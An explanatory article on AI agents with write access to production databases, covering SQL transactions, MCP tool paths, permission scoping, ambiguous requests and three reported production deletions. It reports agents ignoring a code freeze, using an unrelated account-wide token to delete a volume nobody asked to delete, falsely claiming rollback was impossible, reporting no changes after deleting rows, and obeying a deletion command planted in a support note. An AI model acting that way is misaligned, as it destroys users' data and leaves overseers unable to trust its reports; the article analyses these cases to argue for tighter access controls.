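# AI agents with write access to production databases: permission scoping and misread instructions

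## How an agent's request reaches a production database

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls outside software, known as tools, and reads the results until it judges the task done. If one of those tools runs statements on a database, a person can ask for a change in ordinary English and the agent will try to make it. A production database is one that an organisation's real users and business depend on. An agent has write access if it can change the database's stored data, table structure, permissions or settings. Permission scoping uses controls outside the model to restrict an account to named operations on named data in a named environment.

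The subject drew attention because agents had deleted production data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three such cases between July 2025 and April 2026, in which the agents' instructions did not stop them. An agent can do this damage because it misreads or ignores an instruction, takes a step nobody asked for, or obeys a sentence someone planted in the data it is reading. Whatever the cause, a damaging database statement passes through much the same points on its way to the data.

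### Tables, statements and transactions

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row stands for one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one fact about it, such as its date or status. Programs read and change the data by sending statements in a language called SQL. A `SELECT` statement reads rows and normally changes nothing. `INSERT` adds rows, `UPDATE` changes values in existing rows, and `DELETE` removes rows.

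Other statements act on whole tables. `CREATE` makes a table, `ALTER` changes its columns, and `DROP` removes the table and everything in it. Developers call a planned change of this sort a schema migration. `TRUNCATE` removes all of a table's rows at once but keeps the table itself. Database systems tend to control it separately from `DELETE`. Kaya and colleagues note that PostgreSQL has a distinct privilege for it and that MySQL requires the privilege to drop tables.

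An invented shop will serve as the example throughout. It has 1,000 customers and 10,000 orders, of which 1,200 are cancelled. The shop keeps these records in a production database and also runs a staging copy, where its developers try out changes before customers meet them. (Many teams have a third, development copy for work in progress.) The two copies have the same tables and, at the start, the same rows. This statement removes the cancelled orders:

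`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';`

The statement deletes 1,200 rows and leaves 8,800. The `WHERE` clause alone determines which rows are deleted. Without it, the statement is still correct SQL, but it deletes every row and leaves what the PostgreSQL manual's *DELETE* page calls "a valid, but empty table".

Whether anyone can undo such a statement depends first on transactions. A transaction groups several statements so that they take effect together or not at all. Other users of the database see none of its changes until it ends, according to PostgreSQL's *Transactions*. `COMMIT` makes the changes permanent and visible to everyone, while `ROLLBACK` discards them. But a program has to open the transaction explicitly with `BEGIN`. Otherwise, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, PostgreSQL runs in autocommit mode and commits each successful statement immediately.

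Repairing a mistake after it has been committed usually requires a backup. An administrator who also has an archive of the changes made since the backup can restore the backup and replay those changes up to a moment before the mistake, which PostgreSQL's developers call point-in-time recovery. Somebody must set this up beforehand. Kaya and colleagues ran the same 22 scripted mistakes, with no model involved, against four relational systems and found that none offered a way to undo a committed mistake without preparation.

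### From the sentence to the committed change

Suppose a manager at the shop types "Delete the cancelled orders" and means the 1,200 in production. The application she types into, called the host, passes her sentence to the model along with a description of the tools the model can call. The host can check who she is and which connections she has allowed, but it has no independent way to check what she wants deleted.

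The model now chooses a tool and writes a statement. Often it first lists the tables or reads a few rows to learn how the shop spells "cancelled". This takes few tools. The agent in Kaya and colleagues' experiments had one for running a statement, one for listing the tables and other objects, and one for filing a final report, and it could take up to 15 turns. At this step, the model's own reading of the instruction is the only check on what it means.

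Next, the statement has to get from the model to a tool that can run it. A common way to connect agents to tools and data is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. An MCP server is a program that offers named tools, such as one that runs SQL, and the host calls them on the model's behalf in a fixed format.

The Model Context Protocol specification for tools divides the checking between the server and the host's side. The server must validate its inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The host's side should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show her the input before sending it, and keep a log. In standards of this kind, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a host that never asks the manager to confirm anything can still conform. The server's validation can also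 miss harmful requests. If the tool takes a single text argument containing SQL, checking the argument's form establishes only that it is text, so a deletion of 10,000 orders passes just as a deletion of 1,200 does.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions in its revision of July 28, 2026, so each request is now independent and carries its own identifying details. To keep a database transaction open between tool calls, a server must give the model an identifier and receive it back with each later call. If a simple tool runs one statement per call and doesn't do this, the database will normally commit that statement immediately.

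The tool server then connects to the database or reuses an open connection. On most database systems, a connection runs under a role, the account to which an administrator grants permissions. The server logs in to that role with a password, key or token. The database checks this credential, but it doesn't receive the manager's identity or the wording of her request. Unless the developers have set up the server to log in under a separate role for each user, everyone who talks to the agent acts with the same permissions.

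The connection also determines which copy of the shop's database the statement will reach. `DELETE FROM orders` is the same text in production and in staging, so if the server's settings contain the production address, the statement deletes the production orders. Some installations don't separate the two this way. Kaya and colleagues put production and staging side by side in each database system they tested, and in their default setup one identity could change both.

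Once the connection is made, the database engine (the software that executes statements) checks the statement's grammar, looks up the tables and columns it names, and compares the operation with the role's permissions. When someone creates a table in PostgreSQL, only its owner or a superuser (an account exempt from permission checks) can use it at first. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* lists the separate permissions that other roles need. The manager's deletion requires the `DELETE` privilege on the orders table and, because the condition reads the status column, the `SELECT` privilege as well. A role with only these two privileges can delete the cancelled orders, but it can also delete all the others, because the `DELETE` privilege covers the whole table.

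The engine also enforces constraints, which are rules that a developer has declared in the database, such as that no two orders share a number. Many of a business's rules are instead in the code of an ordinary application, where a programmer wrote the SQL statements in advance and a button on a web page only fills in the order number. An agent that writes its own SQL bypasses that code. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports an experiment with six rules. For each rule, two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, received a description of one concrete change and each wrote the SQL for it five times. When the prompt did not mention the rules, every response was a plain `INSERT` or `UPDATE` that would have broken the intended rule without raising an error. The models had no way of knowing the unstated rules, and a person asking for a change seldom states them.

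If the statement passes, the engine executes it and, in autocommit mode, commits it. PostgreSQL replies with the number of rows deleted, as in `DELETE 1200`, and returns the rows themselves only if the statement includes a `RETURNING` clause. If the model had left out the `WHERE` clause, the statement would have passed the same checks in the host, the tool server and the engine, and the reply would have been `DELETE 10000`. Someone who knows the shop would see immediately that the figure is wrong, but by then the deletion would be permanent.

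The agent's report is the last step. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes the model in systems that answer questions from databases as a "translator and summarizer". The model has the same role here, since it turned the request into SQL and now turns the engine's reply into a sentence. No step so far compares that sentence with the state of the tables. Kaya and colleagues made this comparison by recording the state of each database before and after every trial. Of 739 trials in which the agent had caused damage, at least 149, about a fifth, ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these there was no report, nearly always because the agent had run out of turns. Of the 616 reports that agents wrote, at least 26 missed or denied the change. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, with up to 12 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest commercial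 systems. Whatever the model, though, nothing in this path checks the report, so a manager who reads only "I have removed the cancelled orders" cannot tell whether it is accurate.

### Why a wrong write is worse than a wrong read

Much of what researchers know about turning English into SQL comes from systems that only answer questions, and these systems make mistakes fairly often. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that reached 78.1% accuracy on BIRD, a standard collection of database questions, using GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The system runs a candidate query on the database, checks the result or error message, and tries again, making up to four attempts. Retrying like this is sensible for reads because a failed `SELECT` leaves the data unchanged.

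The same loop is dangerous for writes, because running a statement to test it also makes the change. If the agent deletes all 10,000 orders and then sees its mistake, running the correct statement will not help, because no cancelled orders are left and PostgreSQL will return `DELETE 0` rather than an error. Retrying can also apply a change twice. In one task, Kaya and colleagues asked their agents to raise the totals of certain orders by 10%. An agent that makes this change, loses the reply to a network fault and tries again will have raised the totals by 21%.

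A wrong read can also do harm if the manager believes a false sales figure and orders stock based on it, but a person decides whether to act on the answer, and a better query yields the right figure. Once a write is committed, other programs read the changed rows within moments and act on them without a person deciding. If an agent marks all 8,800 remaining orders as cancelled, the shop's payment program may start issuing refunds, its warehouse may stop packing, and customers may receive emails about the cancellation. An administrator can recover the order table by restoring last night's backup, but this doesn't reverse the refunds or recall the emails. She also loses this morning's genuine orders unless she can replay the changes made since the backup.

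### Why teams grant write access at all

A team that only needs to read data can avoid most of this. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that switches its PostgreSQL connection to read-only mode as soon as it opens. The database then rejects any `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `DROP` the model writes. This check works even if the model misreads its instructions, so it is much more reliable than a prompt asking the model to be careful.

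This also prevents the agent from doing much of what people want from it. Staff want to type "Mark order 42 as shipped" and have the order updated. Developers who have an agent build a feature want it to add the column the feature needs, and administrators would like help with failing reports and full disks. Software has been moving in that direction for some time. *AskDB* (2025) presents an agent that handles both queries and database administration from plain-language requests. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes models as developing from query translators into autonomous database administrators. Its benchmark therefore tests table design, table-creation statements, debugging and maintenance, and it includes `UPDATE` and `DELETE`, whereas earlier testing had concentrated on `SELECT`.

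Developers probably grant some write access without much thought. When Kaya and colleagues followed each database system's quick-start instructions, the account provided was usually a superuser, and some systems required no login at all. A developer who connects an agent early in a project, using whatever credential is available, may give it the right to drop every table without deciding to.

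## Production deletions by agents, 2025 and 2026

Three founders have publicly described how an agent deleted their production data: Jason Lemkin of SaaStr in July 2025, Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and Jer Crane of PocketOS in April 2026. All three agents had more access than their work needed. But they made different kinds of mistakes, and a safeguard that prevents one kind may not prevent another.

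### Four causes of a damaging change

An agent misreads an instruction when it acts on a meaning the person did not intend. Suppose a shop manager types "Delete the cancelled orders", meaning those in the staging copy, and the agent deletes them in production. The agent could prevent this by first asking the manager to confirm or listing the rows it is about to delete, because the manager would notice the mistake.

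An agent ignores an instruction when it acts against the instruction's clear wording. If a manager writes "Change nothing until Monday" and the agent deletes orders on Saturday, asking her what she meant would not have prevented the deletion, so something outside the model has to block the DELETE statement.

An unrequested action is a change that an agent makes in pursuit of its task but that no reading of the request called for. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing sales report might delete the orders that make it fail. Nobody can forbid every such action in advance, so the main protection is to give the agent a credential that doesn't permit it.

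The fourth cause is an instruction planted in data, as when a customer writes a command into a support note and the agent obeys it. None of the three founders reports this, but Kaya and colleagues tested it with their small models. They asked agents to summarise five recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete data. The agents followed the instruction in 81 of the 230 trials in which they read that note.

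One deletion can have two causes, since an action nobody requested may also break a standing rule.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a platform on which an agent builds software from plain-language requests. Lemkin was trying it out in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page mentions repeated instructions not to make changes.

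The agent deleted the live database anyway, and Lemkin made this public on July 18. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. His statement indicates that the agent could reach production data while working on the development version. Replit began to separate development from production automatically only after the deletion.

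The agent then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Kaya and colleagues credit the platform's rollback; both are probably describing the same act. According to Replit's explanation of the feature, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

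### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Grigorev runs a platform for online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the evening of February 26, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, doing most of the work. He describes the events almost hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

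The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has created in a state file. `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes whatever the state file lists. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build it again. He stopped the process when he saw the long list of new resources, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

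Grigorev asked the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. While the agent worked on this with AWS's command-line tool, he fetched the old Terraform folder and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, but Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found that logical and let it go ahead. The command would have targeted the duplicates if that evening's state file had still been in place, but with the old file it removed the course platform's database, network and load balancers.

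The deletion happened because Terraform's missing state file was restored. Fortune (2026) attributes it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains how the trouble began, but the missing file only led Terraform to create resources.

The agent's AWS access covered both the course platform and the new website. Grigorev had put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart.

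The deletion erased two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the database and its automated snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says the incident was his fault. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he prioritizes limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command.

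### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The hosting company Railway stored PocketOS's database on a volume, a disk attached to a customer's service. On April 24 an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume.

There are two first-hand accounts. The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. A few days later, Railway published its account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

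According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

He had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's customers cannot restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. He says this token had access to the whole account, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that act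 on a user's behalf, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

The request removed the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

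On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has configured any. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

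Other accounts contradict this. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes the loss of the three months' data as permanent, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, but he wrote it before the recovery, and his later statement supersedes it. Railway claims the recovery was complete, but Crane, as quoted, doesn't say whether he checked every record. PocketOS had been running on the old copy in the meantime, so somebody presumably had to merge its new bookings into the recovered database, a step Abdelwahab does not mention.

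It is harder to establish what the agent was asked to do. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody told it to delete a database, but neither gives the wording of the prompt. In The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the task was to fix the credential mismatch. If so, the deletion was a terrible way of doing what someone had asked, rather than a detour from other work. Jacobs writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, while Crane says it was staging. The OECD's entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but that summary is labeled "AI generated". Crane's version is the best available because he was closest to the events, though he had also contacted lawyers and was blaming two suppliers. Railway also had a stake in how the incident was described, since it had customers to reassure.

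### What the three cases have in common

| | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the founder asked | Build software, but change nothing during the freeze | Delete only the duplicate cloud resources | A routine task in staging (exact wording unpublished) |
| What the agent did | Deleted the production database | Ran `terraform destroy` with an old state file | Deleted the database's volume with one request |
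| Credential | Platform access that reached production from development | AWS access covering the new website and the course platform | Account-wide token from an unrelated file |
| What was lost at first | Production data | Two and a half years of course records, with the snapshots | The live database and its volume backups |
| What brought it back | The platform's rollback | A snapshot that AWS support found | Railway's offsite backups |
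| Likeliest cause | Ignored instruction | Closest to a misreading | Unrequested action |

Instructions did not prevent the deletion in any of these cases. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had asked the agent to remove only duplicates, and Crane had safety rules in his project's configuration. Such instructions influence what a model does next, but nothing forces it to follow them.

Narrower credentials would have mattered more. If Lemkin's agent could have reached only development data, Grigorev's only the new website, and Crane's only staging, the same mistakes would have destroyed things their owners could probably have replaced. Permissions inside the database would not have been enough. Kaya and colleagues place all three deletions in the platform and infrastructure around the database. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agent removed the server or disk that held the data, so the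 database engine never received a statement it could reject.

Kaya and colleagues also observe that the data survived each time in a layer the agent could not reach. This supports having such a layer, but it is weak evidence that lost data will be recoverable. Grigorev and Crane both relied on a provider's staff to find copies that they could not restore themselves. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

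### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Lemkin's agent had earlier given a similar reply, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rating the catastrophe 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware.

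A language model generates a reply like this as it does any other text, from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. By then the conversation includes a deleted database and an owner demanding reasons, so an apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives much the same explanation and notes that agents can also be sycophantic, writing what will appease the user. The reply may be right, but the model has no log of why it chose the earlier step, and "panicked" is a word people often use to explain a blunder.

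A log of tool calls can be used to check a claim in such a reply about whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, but not a claim that it guessed. This matters for PocketOS because the idea that the agent took the volume for a staging volume comes from its own reply. The agent's list of broken rules also needs checking. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the version control program for source code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent was applying the rule by analogy. Crane then presented the reply as an admission that the agent had broken every rule.

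Agents can make false claims even about things that are easy to check, as Lemkin found with the rollback. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent deleted three customers from production and reported that it had made no changes there.

An agent's explanation is somewhat better evidence if written before it acts than afterward. Grigorev's agent said it would run `terraform destroy` and gave a reason before doing so, so knowledge of the damage cannot have shaped the explanation. The stated reason may still not be why the agent chose the command. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security calls the PocketOS agent's explanation "revealing" and concludes that access control had failed. Railway has confirmed the extent of the token's access, which supports his conclusion without the agent's explanation.

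### How many were misreadings

Judging only by what the founders asked and what the agents did, at most one of the three deletions began with a misread instruction. Grigorev gave the agent the archive for comparison, but the agent installed the old state file from it, which looks like a misunderstanding of what the archive was for. His main instruction, to delete only the duplicates, seems to have been clear enough. The agent later misjudged which resources its command would remove, and an agent can make that error even when it fully understands the request.

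Lemkin's freeze instruction was hard to misread. Agents don't always ignore a freeze, however. Kaya and colleagues told their agents that a code freeze was in effect until Monday and asked only how many production orders customers had cancelled. In 324 trials with the default accounts, no agent destroyed any of the rows the researchers had marked for protection. But the task was a single short question that required no changes. Lemkin's agent was building software, so the freeze conflicted with its ordinary work.

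If Crane's account of the task is correct, the agent at PocketOS made a deletion that nobody had requested. A model that understood English perfectly could still have made the same choice.

Three cases cannot show how common each cause is, and publicized cases are probably unrepresentative. Customers notice within hours when a whole database disappears, but a shop may take weeks to discover that an agent misread a request and changed the status of 300 orders, and that error won't make the news. Misreadings could therefore be much more common than these cases suggest.

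### Why the incidents give no rate

There seems to be no published count of production deletions by agents that explains how the cases were found and checked. The AI Incident Database lists SaaStr as incident 1152 and PocketOS, on its *Jer Crane* page, as incident 1469, but its numbering covers AI incidents of every kind. Crane mentions several other complaints about Cursor, including posts on the company's own forum, but doesn't say how many. ITPro quotes Aaron Rose of Check Point, who believes "many more incidents" are happening quietly inside companies. That may well be true, but he gives no figure, and his company sells security products.

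Even a complete list of deletions would not show how often agents delete production data without a count of all the runs in which an agent had write access to production. Three deletions in 3,000 runs would be a far higher rate than three in 300 million. The companies that run these agents may have some of the necessary records, but outsiders reading the news see only the failures.

Controlled experiments include the runs in which nothing goes wrong, but the rate of deletions depends on which tasks the researchers choose. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents using the default accounts permanently destroyed protected rows in 2 of 1,296 trials of four ordinary tasks, such as marking an order as shipped. They did so in 158 of 324 trials when asked to tidy up production by removing everything not on a list, which omitted a backup copy of the orders.

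## How a request for a change is misread

A plain-language request often has several readings, each a different change to the database. An agent misreads the request when it carries out a reading the person didn't intend. Two readings count as different only if they leave the database in different states. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar test to questions. It runs the SQL for two readings and treats the question as ambiguous only if the results differ. Whether two readings differ therefore depends on the data at the time. If all of a shop's cancelled orders are from this year, deleting "the cancelled orders" and deleting "this year's cancelled orders" have the same effect today, but next spring the second would leave the older orders in place.

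An agent can also understand a request correctly but write faulty SQL for it. Asking the person what she meant would not prevent this coding mistake. Someone who sees only the statement and its result may be unable to tell it from a misreading. The definition also assumes that the person has a definite change in mind. A manager who wants "old" orders gone may not have decided how old, and in that case her request has no intended reading until she decides.

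### Three readings of one request

Suppose the shop's manager types "Delete the old cancelled orders." She may mean the orders that customers cancelled over a year ago, of which there are 400:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND cancelled_on < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year';`

She may mean the cancelled orders that customers placed over a year ago, whenever they cancelled them. There are 520 of these:

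`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND placed_on < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year';`

Or "old" may just be how she thinks of cancelled orders in general, in which case she wants all 1,200 gone:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';`

Each statement runs without an error. PostgreSQL would return `DELETE 400`, `DELETE 520` or `DELETE 1200`, and any of these numbers could look right to the manager unless she already knows how many old cancelled orders the shop has.

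Customers can't cancel an order before they place it, so the 400 orders they cancelled over a year ago were also placed over a year ago. The 400 are therefore among the 520, and the 520 are among the 1,200. If the agent deletes only the 400 and the manager wanted all 1,200 gone, it can delete the other 800 afterwards. If it deletes all 1,200 and she meant the 400, the shop loses 800 orders that she wanted to keep.

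This depends on the dates being right. If a faulty import gave some orders a cancellation date earlier than their order date, the narrowest statement could delete orders that the 520-row statement would keep. Starting with the narrowest reading is also safer for deletions than for changes such as a 10% rise in totals, because a later, wider statement would raise the same orders' totals again.

The manager's sentence also doesn't specify whether she means staging or production. The two deletions would have no rows in common, even if the SQL were identical, so the agent can't start with a narrower deletion that fits both readings. If it picks the wrong copy, it deletes rows the manager wanted to keep and leaves the ones she wanted deleted. A mistake in staging usually does far less harm, which is a good reason to prefer staging when in doubt. With three readings of "old" and two copies of the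 database, the five-word request could mean six different changes.

### Where misreadings come from

Misreadings have at least five sources. The table gives one request to the shop's agent for each, with the SQL for two readings.

| What is unclear | Request | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Change the address on order 42 to 12 Mill Road" | `UPDATE orders SET address = '12 Mill Road' WHERE id = 42;` | `UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Road' WHERE id = 7;` (customer 7 placed order 42) |
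| Which environment | "Delete the cancelled orders" | `DELETE FROM staging.orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';` | `DELETE FROM production.orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';` |
| How far the request reaches | "Keep this year's orders and clean up everything else" | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2026-01-01';` | The same statement, then `DROP TABLE orders_backup;` |
| What a business term means | "Close the accounts of inactive customers" | `UPDATE customers SET closed = true WHERE last_login < '2025-10-01';` | `UPDATE customers SET closed = true WHERE last_order < '2025-10-01';` |
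| What must stay unchanged | "Raise the price of the blue mug to £12" | `UPDATE products SET price = 12 WHERE id = 31;` | The same statement, then `UPDATE order_lines SET price = 12 WHERE product_id = 31;` |

The SQL in the table differs between the two environments only because, in this example, both copies are in one database under different names. If each environment had its own connection, the two statements would be identical.

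Phrases such as "clean up" and "everything else" are risky because they specify at most what to keep, and the agent has to work out what to remove. Kaya and colleagues' request to remove everything not on a list had this form, although the agents that destroyed the backup in that case were following the wording literally. A request's grammar can also make its scope ambiguous. In Yin and colleagues' example, "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas," the answer has two rows if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. If the request had been to delete, the second reading would have removed four more rows.

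Business terms such as "inactive" are harder to interpret, because the agent can read every table in the database and still not learn what they mean. A customer who logs in to browse the shop every week but last bought something in 2024 is inactive if the term refers to purchases, but active if it refers to logins. A customer who orders by telephone and never logs in is active by purchases and inactive by logins. Each definition of "inactive" covers customers the other leaves out, so again neither is the cautious choice.

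Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, found this problem when they studied six enterprises building agents to answer questions about their data. Some questions needed knowledge that nobody could infer from the data alone. For example, an analyst has to calculate a stock's volatility from adjusted closing prices, which allow for splits and dividends. The researchers then built a benchmark, on which the best of three agents answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. That figure is a poor guide to how often agents misunderstand terms, since the questions also required them to combine several databases and match badly formatted identifiers. None of the tasks involved changing data.

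People rarely say what must stay unchanged, because it seems too obvious. A manager who asks an agent to raise the price of a mug would not think to add that last month's receipts should stay the same. The unstated business rules in the experiment described earlier are similar.

The receipts example is also close to the boundary between a misreading and an unrequested action. Rewriting the order lines is a misreading because an agent could, at a stretch, take "the price of the blue mug" to mean the price wherever the database stores it. Deleting the order lines because they interfered with the new price would be an unrequested action.

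### Several changes can satisfy one clear request

Even a request that is clear to the person who makes it can correspond to several changes in the database. Kaplan and Davidson's 1981 paper *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* discusses the request "Change the teacher of CS345 from Smith to Jones." A program could make the database show Jones as the teacher of CS345 by changing the link between the course and its teacher, by renaming Smith as Jones, or by changing the number of a course that Jones already teaches to CS345. Some of these changes would have other effects, such as changing Jones's salary to Smith's. Kaplan and Davidson note that the number of changes that literally satisfy a request is usually infinite, mainly because a program can always insert dummy records.

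Wording matters more in a request for a change than in a question. Suppose Dr. Smith teaches CS100 and is also the youngest assistant professor. Questions about "the instructor of CS100" and "the youngest assistant professor" will lead to the same record. But "Change the instructor of CS100 to Dr. Jones" sounds like a new teaching assignment, while "Change Dr. Smith to Dr. Jones" sounds like a correction to a name. An agent that looks up who teaches CS100, finds Dr. Smith, and then works only with the name has discarded the wording it needed to tell which kind of change to make.

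Kaplan and Davidson built a program that listed the candidate changes and ranked them by their side effects on the data the user had already looked at. One example concerned a company where each employee belongs to a department and each department has a manager. The user had listed employees with their managers and then typed "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker." In modern SQL, the program could move Brown to marketing, which Baker manages:

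`UPDATE employees SET department = 'Marketing' WHERE name = 'Brown';`

Or it could put Baker in charge of sales, where Brown works:

`UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker' WHERE name = 'Sales';`

The program moved Brown because putting Baker in charge of sales would also have given a colleague, Adams, a new manager. The number of changed rows would not have helped it choose, since each statement changes one row and PostgreSQL would return `UPDATE 1` for both.

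Two years later, Davidson and Kaplan's *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* showed how the other choice would look to the user. In their example, the system puts Baker in charge of sales and replies "Done." The user then asks for the average salary of Jones's employees and gets $0. The user lists everyone again and only then discovers that two other people have changed managers along with Brown. Davidson and Kaplan also distinguish ambiguous requests from impossible ones, which no change can satisfy, and from "pathological" ones, which a program can carry out only with undesirable side effects.

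Preferring the change with the fewest side effects is a sensible default, but it can go wrong. The program counted only effects on data the user had seen, so if the user had looked only at employees and managers, it would ignore the change of department when it moved Brown to marketing. If the company had just promoted Baker to head of sales, the program's choice would have been wrong and the change to Adams's manager would have been correct. Kaplan and Davidson accept that their rule can fail and expect that a program with more knowledge of the subject would do better. Today's language models have much more general knowledge and would be unlikely to rename Smith. But they can't take Baker's promotion into account unless somebody tells them about it or it is recorded somewhere they can read.

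### How agents do on unclear requests

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on deliberately unclear requests. Of the 600 tasks in the full benchmark, 410 are analysis questions and 190 are data management tasks, which cover inserting, updating and deleting rows and changing tables. The average task contains 3.89 ambiguities. Some are in the wording, such as "elderly people" with no age given. Others come from gaps in the documentation, such as when the meaning of "urgent care" depends on a score whose definition the researchers had removed. The databases also have missing values, and a request may not specify how to treat them.

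A model could resolve these ambiguities by questioning a simulated user, another language model that had access to the correct answer but could reveal only some of it. If the model got the first request right, it received a follow-up that often depended on the changes it had just made. Huo and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the model's SQL passed the tests for both requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a setting with a fixed conversational format, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, 16.33%. In a setting where GPT-5 could decide when to explore the database and when to ask the user, it completed 17.00%, the best result of the seven models there. Its low conversational score seems to have come more from difficulty finding out what the user meant than from difficulty writing SQL. Its success rate rose considerably when Huo and colleagues gave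 it the clarifications that two other models had obtained.

Requests are hard to interpret partly because ambiguities multiply. A request with four ambiguities, each with two possible readings, can be interpreted in 16 ways, and usually only one is what the person meant. The models could also ask only a limited number of questions. Huo and colleagues ran each test only once because of the cost.

Data management tasks were easier than analysis questions. When GPT-5 chose its own steps, it got the first request right in 58.42% of data management tasks and 15.61% of analysis tasks. Huo and colleagues suggest that data management follows more standard patterns. GPT-5 still failed the first request in about four in ten data management tasks, and only 30.00% of these tasks were complete after the follow-up.

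These scores date from 2025 and may not hold for current models. The version of *BIRD-INTERACT* in the 2026 proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the same figures and still calls GPT-5 the most recent flagship. Scores for newer models on the full set are hard to find. In *Learning to Retrieve* (June 2026), Wang, Kuang and colleagues used the full set to test a system that gives an agent lessons from its earlier tasks. The system raised the success rate and reduced the number of turns, but the tests still used GPT-5.

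The scores also don't measure damage. Two thirds of the tasks are analysis questions, where a wrong answer leaves the data unchanged. Even for writes, the score doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Suppose the shop's manager wanted to delete the 520 cancelled orders placed over a year ago. One agent writes SQL that fails with an error and changes nothing. Another deletes 400 of those orders and can still delete the other 120. A third deletes all 1,200, including 680 that the manager wanted to keep. All three would score zero. So a completion rate of 17.00% doesn't mean that the other 83% of tasks ended in a harmful change, and a model with a higher rate could still do more harm if its remaining failures were worse.

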